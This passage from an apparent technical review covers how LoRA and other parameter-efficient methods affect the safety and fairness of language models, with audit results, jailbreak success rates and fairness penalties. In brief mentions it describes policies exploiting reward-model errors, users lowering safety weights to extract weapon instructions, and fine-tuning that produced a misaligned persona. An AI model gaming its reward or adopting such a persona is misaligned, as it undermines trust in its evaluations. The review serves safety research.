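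The same reward models were used to train the policies and to score their helpfulness and harmlessness, and they agreed with human preferences only about 80% of the time. A policy that exploited their errors would look better than it was. GPT-4's judgments broadly agreed with the reward models, so this is less of a concern for the overall ranking of the methods.

Guo and colleagues gave EvoPref and several gradient-based methods the same amount of compute. On 500 adversarial prompts, 91.2% of EvoPref's responses were safe, compared with 89.2% for DPO. The archive's most safety-focused adapter reached 93.8%. Llama Guard 3 both guided the search and classified these responses, so the gains may be partly specific to that classifier.

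EvoPref's hypervolume was about 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the best rival evolutionary method. A random baseline reached 0.75, so most of the score didn't require a sophisticated search. DPO had no hypervolume score because it produced only one model. Guo and colleagues did not compare EvoPref with Rewarded Soups or with a series of DPO models trained on different weights, so their results don't show that evolution finds a better front than gradient-based training.

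### Which parameters and objectives the experiments covered

Most of these experiments trained only a small share of the parameters:

| Method | Parameters trained | Objectives in the language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | LoRA adapters | Summary quality, factual accuracy, general answer quality |
| RiC | 0.64 billion in the tests by Li and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour, summary quality |
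| HoE | Routers, on top of frozen adapters | 16 objectives, including helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and mathematics |
| COS-DPO | LoRA adapters and a trainable prefix | Helpfulness, harmlessness |
| EvoPref | LoRA adapters | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty |

None of the tests in the table used fairness to social groups as an objective. He and colleagues name safety, helpfulness, humour and faithfulness as aims for MOC, but not fairness. Most of these methods need a score for each response, so a stereotype score would be easier to add than a measure of the gap between groups. EvoPref could use that measure directly, because its search needs only one score per adapter and no gradient.

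The experiments show that adapters can produce a range of trade-offs, but no experiment compares the same method with and without adapters, so the results don't show how much of the Pareto front a low-rank adapter misses.

### Letting users choose the weight on safety

Letting users control the safety weight may defeat the purpose of safety training, because the people it is meant to stop are among those with the strongest reason to lower the weight. Someone who wanted instructions for a weapon would choose the setting that gives complete answers.

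The developer can limit the range of weights users can choose, for instance by letting them make a model more cautious than the default but not less. However, limiting the weight does not by itself limit harm, because a small change in the weight can change the policy greatly when the KL penalty is weak. The developer therefore has to measure safety at the least cautious setting available and set the range based on the result. A constraint could also set a minimum level of safety, leaving users to choose among the trade-offs that meet it.

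If the developer runs the model, its software can reject weights outside the allowed range. Limits are easier to bypass in RiC because its targets are text in the prompt. A user might be able to type in a low safety target, so the developer would need to filter out such text.

If the developer publishes the model's parameters, software around the model offers no protection. Publishing the separate models that a Rewarded Soup combines would be especially risky, since one of them is trained for helpfulness alone, which made Mistral-7B much less safe in the GAPO experiments.

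Building the limit into training is safer. COS-DPO could sample only trade-off weights within the permitted range. A model soup could average two models that both gave safety substantial weight, instead of two models each trained on a single objective. Neither change would make the limit secure, because users could still enter weights outside the training range, extrapolate beyond the two averaged models, or fine-tune the published model again.

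A collection of separate adapters is simpler to limit, because the developer can delete the unsafe ones. About a third of the adapters in EvoPref's archive favoured helpfulness and had only moderate safety scores. Guo and colleagues also warn that the search could find adversarial behaviour, and advise inspecting the adapters before deployment. A typical archive has 187 adapters, so inspecting them would be a substantial job.

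The case for user choice is weaker still when other people bear the consequences. A user can reasonably decide how blunt a model's advice about their own life should be. But if an employer lowers the weight on fairness in a model that screens job applications, the harm falls on the applicants, who have no access to the setting.

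## What parameter-efficient fine-tuning does to safety and fairness by itself

Fine-tuning on harmless data can change how safe and fair a model is, even when neither is a training objective. A balancing method that trains only an adapter is therefore worth the extra effort only if it does better than the same adapter trained for the task alone. Taraghi and colleagues measured this baseline for LoRA and three other PEFT methods in an audit first posted in November 2025 and since revised.

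### Four ways to train a few parameters

LoRA adds a low-rank change to the weight matrices. IA³ rescales the signals that pass between them. In each layer of a language model, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes it. Each token has a key, which affects how strongly later tokens draw on it, and a value, which is the information they take. IA³ learns three vectors per layer and multiplies them, entry by entry, with the keys $k$, the values $v$ and the signal $h$ inside the feed-forward network:

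$$k \to \ell_k \odot k, \qquad v \to \ell_v \odot v, \qquad h \to \ell_h \odot h$$

An entry of 1.1 strengthens one component of the signal by 10%. All entries start at 1, so training begins from the original model, as it does with LoRA. Rescaling the output of a 4096 by 4096 matrix takes 4,096 parameters, compared with 32,768 for LoRA at rank 4.

Prompt-Tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it, and Prompt-Tuning puts extra trainable vectors, called virtual tokens, in front of the user's prompt. These vectors need not correspond to real words. Twenty virtual tokens of 4,096 numbers each add 81,920 parameters. P-Tuning also trains virtual tokens, but generates them with a small additional network.

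LoRA and IA³ are adapter-based methods, and the other two are prompt-based. Prompt-based methods add virtual tokens that usually alter the model's input before any training, so they may disrupt the model's behavior even if they learn nothing. The choice between the two families affects few people, because nearly all public PEFT models use LoRA.

### How the audit worked

Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-following versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 20,800 examples from UltraFeedback or UltraChat, two cleaned conversation datasets. Six training settings varied the dataset, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the training method (supervised fine-tuning or DPO). A technical problem prevented DPO runs for Gemma. Three runs of each remaining combination gave 264 models. The researchers removed 10 that produced invalid probabilities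 and 19 whose usefulness had collapsed, leaving 235.

The safety score is the percentage of responses to HEx-PHI that the guard model Llama Guard 2 labelled safe. Fairness comes from a corrected version of BBQ-Lite, a shorter BBQ, with 15,876 questions. GPT-4o rated usefulness on 100 prompts held back from training. The original models started from very different levels:

| Model | Safety | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous |
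|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.9 | 57% | 90% | 0.16 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.1 | 28% | 87% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9 | 95% | 80% | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2 | 66% | 83% | 0.11 |

### What happened to safety

Average safety fell by 2.58 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. This average weights the four methods about equally, but nearly everyone uses LoRA, so it is less representative of common practice.

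The methods differed more clearly. IA³ raised safety significantly, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning lowered it. Taraghi and colleagues describe the gains from adapters in general as significant, but their test for LoRA gives a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. LoRA did significantly better than P-Tuning, but not significantly better than Prompt-Tuning. P-Tuning's results also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, compared with 3.1 for IA³.

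The results also depended on the starting model. Gemma was the only model whose safety fell significantly, and Mistral varied most. LoRA and IA³ often made Mistral safer, while P-Tuning caused some of its largest drops in safety. Mistral's developers had released it without specific safety training, so it had more room to improve than Llama.

Some of the largest losses were in categories where the original models had been safest, including child abuse content and adult content. Malware was the only category that improved significantly. Each category has only 30 prompts, so a single response changes a model's score in that category by 3.3 points.

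Safety fell significantly after supervised fine-tuning but not after DPO, although a direct comparison of the two methods found no significant difference. To test a different task, the researchers trained another 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, using only supervised fine-tuning. Safety again fell significantly, by about as much as in matched runs trained on conversations.

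### What happened to fairness

Fairness accuracy fell significantly on both halves of BBQ-Lite. It fell more on ambiguous questions, where a quarter of the results dropped by at least 13 percentage points. On these questions, the fine-tuned models more often named a person without evidence. Accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality.

IA³ was the only method with no significant loss on any fairness measure. LoRA significantly reduced accuracy on ambiguous questions, and no test found a significant difference in fairness between LoRA and either prompt-based method. The advantage of adapters is well supported for IA³ but not for LoRA, which is the adapter people use. DPO harmed fairness less than supervised fine-tuning did, and a lower learning rate also helped.

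*Beyond Bias Scores* reports a similar pattern in models of 0.5 to 5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a specific task improved their answers to disambiguated questions but made them worse at handling ambiguity. Ordinary training examples nearly always have a substantive answer, so they may teach a model to give one even when it should not.

### Changing the size of the adapter

Taraghi and colleagues trained 84 more models to check whether their results depended on each method's settings. All runs in this test used supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, with five passes and the lower learning rate. The table shows average changes from the original models. Safety and accuracy are in percentage points, and a negative change in bias means the score moved closer to zero.

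| Method and setting | Safety | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | +4.9 | −5.9 | +0.2 | +0.007 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +6.1 | −7.4 | −7.3 | −0.017 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +7.1 | −6.0 | −8.1 | −0.018 |
| IA³, scaling queries | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| IA³, scaling keys | +0.9 | −8.5 | −1.2 | +0.016 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 20 tokens | −6.3 | −9.4 | −12.5 | −0.040 |
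| Prompt-Tuning, 50 tokens | −8.2 | −26.7 | −13.5 | −0.021 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 100 tokens | −13.2 | −32.8 | −24.3 | −0.061 |
| P-Tuning, 20 tokens | −15.3 | −21.6 | −9.6 | −0.002 |
| P-Tuning, 50 tokens | +2.3 | −24.0 | −19.3 | −0.027 |
| P-Tuning, 100 tokens | +2.6 | −22.3 | −18.1 | −0.030 |

At every rank, LoRA made the models safer but lowered their accuracy on ambiguous questions. General caution cannot explain both changes, because a more cautious model would answer "unknown", the correct answer to these questions, more often. The safety gain was also uneven across models. Llama and Gemma could gain at most 6.1 and 7.9 points before reaching 100, so at least half of the total gain at rank 16 must have come from Qwen and Mistral.

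Prompt-Tuning lowered the bias score by moving the models closer to random guessing, which does not make them fairer. With 100 virtual tokens, average accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from about 62% to 29%, which is below chance. By a rough calculation from the averages, the share of errors that followed a stereotype fell from 67% before training to 55% after it.

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that the settings change the size of the effects but not the broad pattern. P-Tuning does not fit this conclusion well, because it lowered safety by 15.3 points with 20 tokens but raised it slightly, though more than IA³ did, with 50 or 100. The evidence that prompt-based methods harm fairness accuracy is more consistent, since both methods reduced it at every length.

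The tests had little power to detect differences between settings. Each comparison had four pairs of results, one per model, so the paired test could not give a p-value below 0.125. Ambiguous accuracy was lower in all four models when IA³ scaled keys instead of queries, and the p-value was 0.125.

That difference is surprising because attention multiplies queries with keys, so scaling one has much the same effect as scaling the other. The results for scaling queries, LoRA at rank 4 and 20 virtual tokens came from the main study, while the rest came from later runs. Some of the differences may therefore reflect a change between the two rounds. Four fairness changes of zero also suggest that the original version of IA³ barely altered the models' answers at this learning rate. An adapter that learns very little will look safe and fair but may not be very useful.

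### Why the scores rose and fell together

Taraghi and colleagues also used rank correlation to test whether the models that gained most on one score tended to gain most on another. Changes in usefulness, safety and fairness accuracy tended to go together. Disambiguated bias tended to fall as these scores rose, but ambiguous bias had no clear relationship with usefulness or safety. A developer who improves usefulness or safety therefore has little reason to expect less stereotyping on ambiguous questions.

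The relationship between the scores varied by method and model. With adapters, especially IA³, safety correlated weakly or negatively with the other scores. Mistral's scores moved together most consistently, and its bias tended to fall as it became safer and more useful. Gemma's bias tended to rise as its other scores improved.

A positive correlation across models does not show that a developer can make one model safer without making it less useful. Suppose four fine-tuned models changed as follows:

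| Model | Change in usefulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt-based model | −20 | −15 |
| Second prompt-based model | −15 | −20 |
| First adapter | 0 | +5 |
| Second adapter | +5 | 0 |

The rank correlation between usefulness and safety across all four models is 0.6, because the prompt-based models did worse on both. But within each pair, the more useful model is less safe. Damaging a model moves it inside the Pareto front and lowers several scores at once, while a trade-off appears when a developer moves along the front. None of the audit's training runs varied the priority given to safety, so the correlations mostly reflect how much each run damaged its model. Measuring the trade-off would require training the same model with the same method at several safety weights or limits.

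### Judges, failed models and a single fairness test

The safety results depend on an automated judge, Llama Guard 2, which Taraghi and colleagues checked by having GPT-4.1 label 19,800 of the same responses. The two judges agreed on 86% to 93% of responses, depending on the fine-tuning method, and ranked the methods in the same order. Llama Guard 2 labelled 17.8% of IA³'s responses and 34.1% of P-Tuning's unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labelled 21.1% and 32.5% unsafe, so the gap between adapter and prompt methods was smaller under GPT-4.1. The check covered only fine-tuned models, so it supports the ranking but does not confirm that LoRA or IA³ made the original models safer.

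Removing failed models also affected the results. The researchers removed at least 15 of the 18 Llama models trained with Prompt-Tuning, so the main results for that combination come from three models at most. The GPT-4.1 check used responses from every run. Based on Llama Guard 2's labels in that check, safety under Prompt-Tuning was about 10 points lower than in the original models, compared with 6.3 points lower in the filtered results. For the other methods, the two calculations give nearly the same result.

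Leaving out broken models that cannot hold a conversation is reasonable when assessing what a developer would release, but it understates the risk that a training run will fail. Including them could distort the safety results, because guard models can misjudge incoherent text.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they used LoRA to train four models on harmless tasks. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful, for the version of each model that was most accurate on its task.

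| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science reasoning | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The 48.7% and 35.8% figures are misleading because Llama Guard 3 labelled many meaningless single-letter replies unsafe. The multiple-choice task had taught the Qwen models to reply this way, and they often did so even when asked for something dangerous. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on mathematics is less suspect, and it resembles the audit's result for Mistral, which also started from a low level of safety.

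The measured change in safety also depended on the prompts. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring how coherent the responses are as well as how safe they are.

The audit's fairness results come from BBQ-Lite alone, so they cover stereotypes in multiple-choice answers but not the quality of help that different groups receive. Bias scores on BBQ also depend on how the question is asked. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that the ambiguous bias score for age in Llama 3.2 3B ranged from 0.11 to 0.32 across 22 combinations of prompts. The audit's average changes in bias with LoRA were below 0.02, so they may not hold for other wordings. The accuracy losses are larger, but some could come from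 models that no longer reply in the required format.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

The audit has no fully fine-tuned models, so it cannot show whether the changes came from training only a few parameters or would have come from any training on the same data. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared the group fairness of low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, to translate from Turkish and to model restaurant and shop reviews. They also trained two vision models to classify faces.

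LoRA was sometimes less fair than full fine-tuning and sometimes fairer, with no consistent pattern. In hate-speech detection, the worst-served group did about equally well under both methods. In face classification, LoRA looked less fair with the weaker vision model but not with the stronger one. Rank had little effect on fairness once it was high enough for the task.

The translation test shows how much the training data can matter. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to choose between them. Models trained on balanced examples used "he" and "she" about equally, while models trained on stereotyped examples learned the stereotype under both methods. LoRA reduced the effect in Llama-2 but not in Mistral.

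These results are compatible with the audit, because LoRA can make a model less fair than it was before fine-tuning while doing no more harm than full fine-tuning. But the measurements for text generation were fragile. When Ding and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about the gender of 50,000 reviewers, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 answered "yes" more than 99% of the time and the LoRA version answered "no" 99% of the time. Reversing the meaning of "yes" did not change this, so the answers reflected a bias toward one word rather than a prediction of gender. To reduce the problem, they used "male" and "female" in their main results.

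More recent comparisons suggest that the learning rate explains some of the apparent differences. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO amplified a gender-related bias in the preference data in a test on a model of 0.5 billion parameters. Rank-32 LoRA needed a learning rate ten times as high as full fine-tuning to produce almost the same amplification. It reached 0.95 and 0.99 on two measures, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for full fine-tuning, in a single run of each method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on a classifier for unsafe prompts. The results were inconclusive until the researchers tuned the learning rate for each method, after which LoRA averaged 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1% over 15 runs each. The audit used the same two learning rates for all four PEFT methods, so it may have favoured the methods that work best at those rates.

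Tuning does not remove every difference between low-rank methods and full fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that low-rank fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 on code with hidden flaws made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, while full fine-tuning hardly did so. The training data was not harmless, and the effect may be specific to this family of models.

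The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that LoRA weakened the safety of every language model it tested. Two models that had given no harmful answers before fine-tuning gave them to between 14% and 32% of prompts afterwards. Those two models had no room to improve, but the least safe model in the test also got worse, unlike Mistral in the audit. The two studies used different datasets and judges, so their results don't show which factor caused the difference.

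*SPQR* (2025) found that in image generators, LoRA often preserved safety at least as well as full fine-tuning. Raising the rank from 4 to 8 to 16 weakened safety in that study but improved it in the audit, so a developer cannot rely on either a low or a high rank to protect a model.

### Adding a fairness penalty to LoRA

A model can also improve for every group while its error rates become less equal across groups. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), LoRA cut a speech-recognition model's word error rate from 21.6% to 17.7%. The groups that the model already served best improved most, so the ratio of the error rate for Black speakers to the rate for Asian speakers rose from 1.99 to 2.20.

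Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, tried to prevent such gaps by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \big(\mathcal{L}_g(\theta) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}(\theta)\big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average loss for group $g$, and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the mean of those averages. The weight $\lambda$ stays fixed during training, so the objective is a weighted sum of accuracy and equality rather than a constraint.

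With a large enough $\lambda$, the total loss can fall when the model gets worse for one group and no better for the other, which is called levelling down. Suppose two equally large groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, so the average is 0.4 and the penalty is $0.08\lambda$. Raising the first group's loss to 0.6 removes the penalty but increases the average to 0.6. This raises the total from 0.48 to 0.6 when $\lambda = 1$, but lowers it from 1.2 to 0.6 when $\lambda = 10$. Sukumaran and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100 and report that they never saw levelling down.

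They tested three vision models on image classification. The groups in the penalty were classes of image, such as land birds and water birds, not groups of people. The table shows each model's F1 score on the class it recognised worst. The F1 score combines missed and mistaken identifications, and higher is better.

| Dataset and model | LoRA | LoRA with penalty | Full fine-tuning | Full with penalty |
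|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, CLIP | 87.2 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| GeoDE, DINO | 87.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| GeoDE, ViT | 86.8 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 72.7 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| Waterbirds, DINO | 77.1 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 82.1 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 76.1 |

With LoRA, the penalty changed the worst class's score by less than 2 points in every case, and in two cases the score fell. Most of the changes are within the variation between the three runs of each method. On Waterbirds, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning made a much larger difference than the penalty did. The penalty's clearest gain was also on Waterbirds, where it reduced CLIP's gap in correct identifications between birds on land and water backgrounds from 43.9 to 37.8 points. It made no real difference to this gap for DINO.

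Sukumaran and colleagues found no consistent effect of rank, and low ranks often did as well as high ones. They contrast this with earlier work on language models, in which LoRA approached the fairness of full fine-tuning only as the rank increased.

To use such a penalty for social groups, a developer needs to know which group each training example concerns. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) relaxes this requirement by using one dataset with task labels and another with sensitive attributes, so the developer who trains the adapter does not need both for the same person.

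## Whether the balancing methods still work when only an adapter is trained

Training only an adapter can move the model in far fewer directions than full fine-tuning can, and a balancing method has to choose each update from those directions. Depending on which directions remain, this limit can create a conflict between objectives or remove an existing one.

### How an adapter changes a trade-off

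In the earlier model with two trainable weights, the gradients are $(4, 0)$ for the usefulness loss and $(-1, 1)$ for the safety loss. When both weights can change, MGDA finds an update that lowers both losses. If an adapter can change only the first weight, the gradients become 4 and −1, so any step that improves one objective worsens the other. MGDA would give usefulness a weight of 0.2 and safety a weight of 0.8, get a weighted average gradient of zero, and stop, although the full model could still improve on both.

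If the adapter could change only the second weight, the gradients would be 0 and 1. Training could then improve safety without affecting usefulness.

This example is a simplification. A real adapter has many dimensions, and the directions open to it move during training. LoRA starts with $B$ at zero and random numbers in $A$. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, one step of gradient descent changes $B$ by $-\eta\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^\top$, which changes the weights by

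$$\Delta W = -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^\top A$$

Full fine-tuning would change the weights by $-\eta G$. The factor $A^\top A$ keeps the part of the gradient that lies in the $r$ directions set by the rows of $A$ and removes the rest. *LoRA-GA²* (He and Fan, 2026) shows that the same formula approximately describes a series of small steps, with the sum of their gradients in place of $G$.

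For a matrix with 4,096 columns, a random $A$ of rank 16 keeps on average 1/256 of a gradient's squared length. The balance between objectives changes when the adapter keeps more of one gradient than of another. If every gradient shrank equally, training would only slow down, and a higher learning rate could make up for it. For gradients that lie along a single input direction, the retained share varies randomly by about 35% of its average at rank 16 and by about 140% at rank 1. Gradients that spread over many directions vary less, so the random $A$ should seriously distort the balance only at very low ranks.

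Later in training, the distortion may no longer be random. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature*, describe what happens when a step changes the two matrices by small amounts $\delta_B$ and $\delta_A$:

$$\Delta W \approx \frac{\alpha}{r}\big(\delta_B A + B\,\delta_A\big)$$

The available directions therefore depend on the current $A$ and $B$, which earlier steps produced. An objective with large gradients influences those steps most, so it may also affect which directions are left for the other objectives.

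### Attempts to correct the distortion

*GA-LoRA*, a 2026 thesis from the American University of Beirut, distinguishes two kinds of distortion that an adapter can cause in multi-objective training. In directional distortion, the adapter's update points in a different direction from the update that full fine-tuning would make. In trade-off distortion, the adapter shortens the objectives' gradients by different amounts.

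The thesis tests two ways of reweighting the objectives. GA-LoRA-Norm balances the lengths of the gradients inside the adapter's trainable space. GA-LoRA-Geo estimates the fraction of each full gradient that remains in this space and divides that objective's weight by it. In the example where only the first weight can change, the safety gradient shrinks from a length of 1.41 to 1, so its weight would rise by a factor of 1.41. The two gradients would then be 4 and −1.41, which still conflict because reweighting can restore an objective's influence but can't add a direction that the adapter lacks.

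The other correction therefore changes the adapter's directions. GA-LoRA periodically extracts the strongest components of the accumulated update and rebuilds the two matrices around them. Since this relies on updates already made, it may be slow to find directions that were unavailable to the adapter from the start.

The experiments trained Llama 3.2 models (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion) using DPO on preference pairs for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Compared with ordinary LoRA, GA-LoRA-Geo generally ranked more validation pairs correctly and often stayed closer to the reference model. The gains were largest for harmlessness and for the bigger models. Results on downstream benchmarks, which test the models' behaviour, were mixed. The corrections thus made training follow its objective more closely but did not reliably improve the models' responses.

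*Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a low rank makes gradients conflict more often, because they share fewer dimensions. Its method, Ortho-LoRA, checks for conflicts separately in the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$. When two tasks' gradients conflict, it removes the component of one that opposes the other.

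The Ortho-LoRA paper trained a single adapter on three language classification tasks, using RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model. At rank 8, separate adapters for each task averaged 89.9, a shared adapter 88.4, and a shared adapter with Ortho-LoRA 89.6. Ortho-LoRA therefore recovered 80% of the loss from sharing, although the paper's abstract gives 95%. The gain from Ortho-LoRA shrank from 1.3 points at rank 4 to 0.7 at rank 32.

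This pattern fits the argument about low rank, but a small adapter may simply have too little capacity for three tasks. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the paper gives scores for separate adapters only at rank 8. The experiment also doesn't include a model fully fine-tuned on all three tasks, and none of the tasks concerns safety or fairness.

### How a low rank can protect existing abilities

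The same limit can help a developer add safety without disturbing anything else. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on three DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests, once by full fine-tuning and once with rank-1 LoRA in the feed-forward layers, and measured safety and reasoning after every pass through the data.

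Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, though it dropped slightly in some cases. The tests used harmful requests and reasoning problems, so they didn't measure whether the models began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with ordinary chat models, using both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. In the table, "attacks" is the percentage of jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak that succeeded, and MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. "Full" and "LoRA" used safety data alone, while "mixed" is full fine-tuning on safety and general data together.

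| Model and training | Attacks: before | Full | Mixed | LoRA | MMLU: before | Full | Mixed | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 40.1 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 7.8 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 18.3 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 0.5 | 54.5 | 9.3 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 56.7 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 7.2 | 56.8 | 6.3 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 40.1 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
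| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 18.3 | 6.5 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 54.5 | 11.8 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 56.7 | 0.1 | 37.2 | 40.0 | 56.8 | 0.2 | 53.0 | 55.1 |

With supervised fine-tuning, LoRA stopped most of the attacks that had previously succeeded and lowered MMLU scores by at most 3.4 points. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped nearly every attack but lowered the MMLU scores of Llama and Mistral far below the 25% expected from guessing. Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless requests.

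LoRA's advantage was less clear with DPO. LoRA left all three models more vulnerable than full fine-tuning on the same data did, though it kept their general knowledge. Compared with full fine-tuning on mixed data, LoRA was safer for Llama, about equal for Qwen on these attacks, and less safe for Mistral. Two other sets of attacks succeeded against Mistral 18.9% and 24.8% of the time with LoRA, compared with 5.8% and 9.0% with full fine-tuning on mixed data.

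Training settings may explain part of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. A fully fine-tuned model that refuses general-knowledge questions was probably trained too aggressively or for too long, and gentler training might have preserved more of its abilities.

LoRA's best possible Pareto front can't be better than that of full fine-tuning, but LoRA did better in these tests because the training loss rewarded only safe answers. The loss included no term for preserving reasoning or general knowledge. LoRA's low rank helped preserve them by leaving many of the weights' existing functions unchanged, so it acted like a second objective. This benefit should shrink when the loss already includes usefulness, as it does in the balancing methods.

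### Two explanations for the protection

Xue and Mirzasoleiman give a mathematical explanation based on linear regression. The model starts with a base task, which stands for reasoning, and then learns a new task, which stands for safety. The two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions. The new task's data contain a little noise in the base task's directions, but the right answers don't depend on it. Full fine-tuning therefore eventually makes the model stop using those directions, and it forgets the base task.

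For LoRA, the result depends on each task's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the new task needs rank $r_{\text{new}}$ and the adapter has at least that rank, then, apart from a small error,

$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\, \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{\text{intrinsic dimension of the base task}}$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that always predicts zero. Suppose safety needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 5. The bound is 4% of $C$ if the base task has an intrinsic dimension of 100, but 80% if it has a dimension of 5. LoRA should therefore work best for adding a simple behaviour to a model with a complex ability.

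A companion result limits what a small adapter can learn. If the new task has intrinsic dimension $d$, its loss with a rank-$r$ adapter stays at or above $C(1 - r/d)$. A task spread evenly over 10 directions would keep at least 60% of its loss with a rank-4 adapter. An adapter trained for usefulness, safety and fairness needs a high enough rank to learn all three, so a rank that is enough for learning to refuse may be too low.

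The theory leaves out much of the problem because its tasks use perpendicular directions and so never truly conflict. In this theory, full fine-tuning would also forget less if it stopped early. Test results also differ on when LoRA protects a model. LoRA did not give a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute this result to instruction-following being simpler than reasoning. But Mou and colleagues got good results on three larger instruction-following models, so model size or the choice of tests may matter more.

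Mou and colleagues explain their results geometrically. They compared the main input directions of each weight change with those of the original weights, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This agrees with *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, which found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices.

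Chance alone would also produce low similarity. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and even the highest value among thousands of pairs would usually be below 0.1. LoRA starts from random directions, so much of the separation may come from its starting point and have little to do with safety. Chance does not explain everything, however, since adapters trained on finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and damaged general abilities more.

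### Training an adapter on safety and usefulness together

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) put both objectives into the training data. The experiments used LoRA and DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which acted as agents using simulated software tools. Other language models scored each attempt at a task from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

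In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't give the new dose. An agent that guessed the dose scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the agent asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Agents typically scored 3 on both if they used the tools to find a safe course of action and carried it out.

The training data included such attempts, but the models did not learn to produce them consistently. Across all the training runs, models that became safer became less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on the average of the two scores only gave another point on this line. 84% of the effect of safety training survived a later round of training for helpfulness.

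The adapter may not have limited these models' performance. Ranks 16 and 64 gave roughly the same results, and the data for the averaged score contained far fewer usable pairs than the data for either objective alone. Memory limits ruled out full fine-tuning. Plaut cites Thinking Machines' finding that high-rank LoRA closely matches full fine-tuning, but that finding comes from training on one objective at a time. The study also combined the objectives only by simple averaging, so a constraint or a gradient-based method might have done better.

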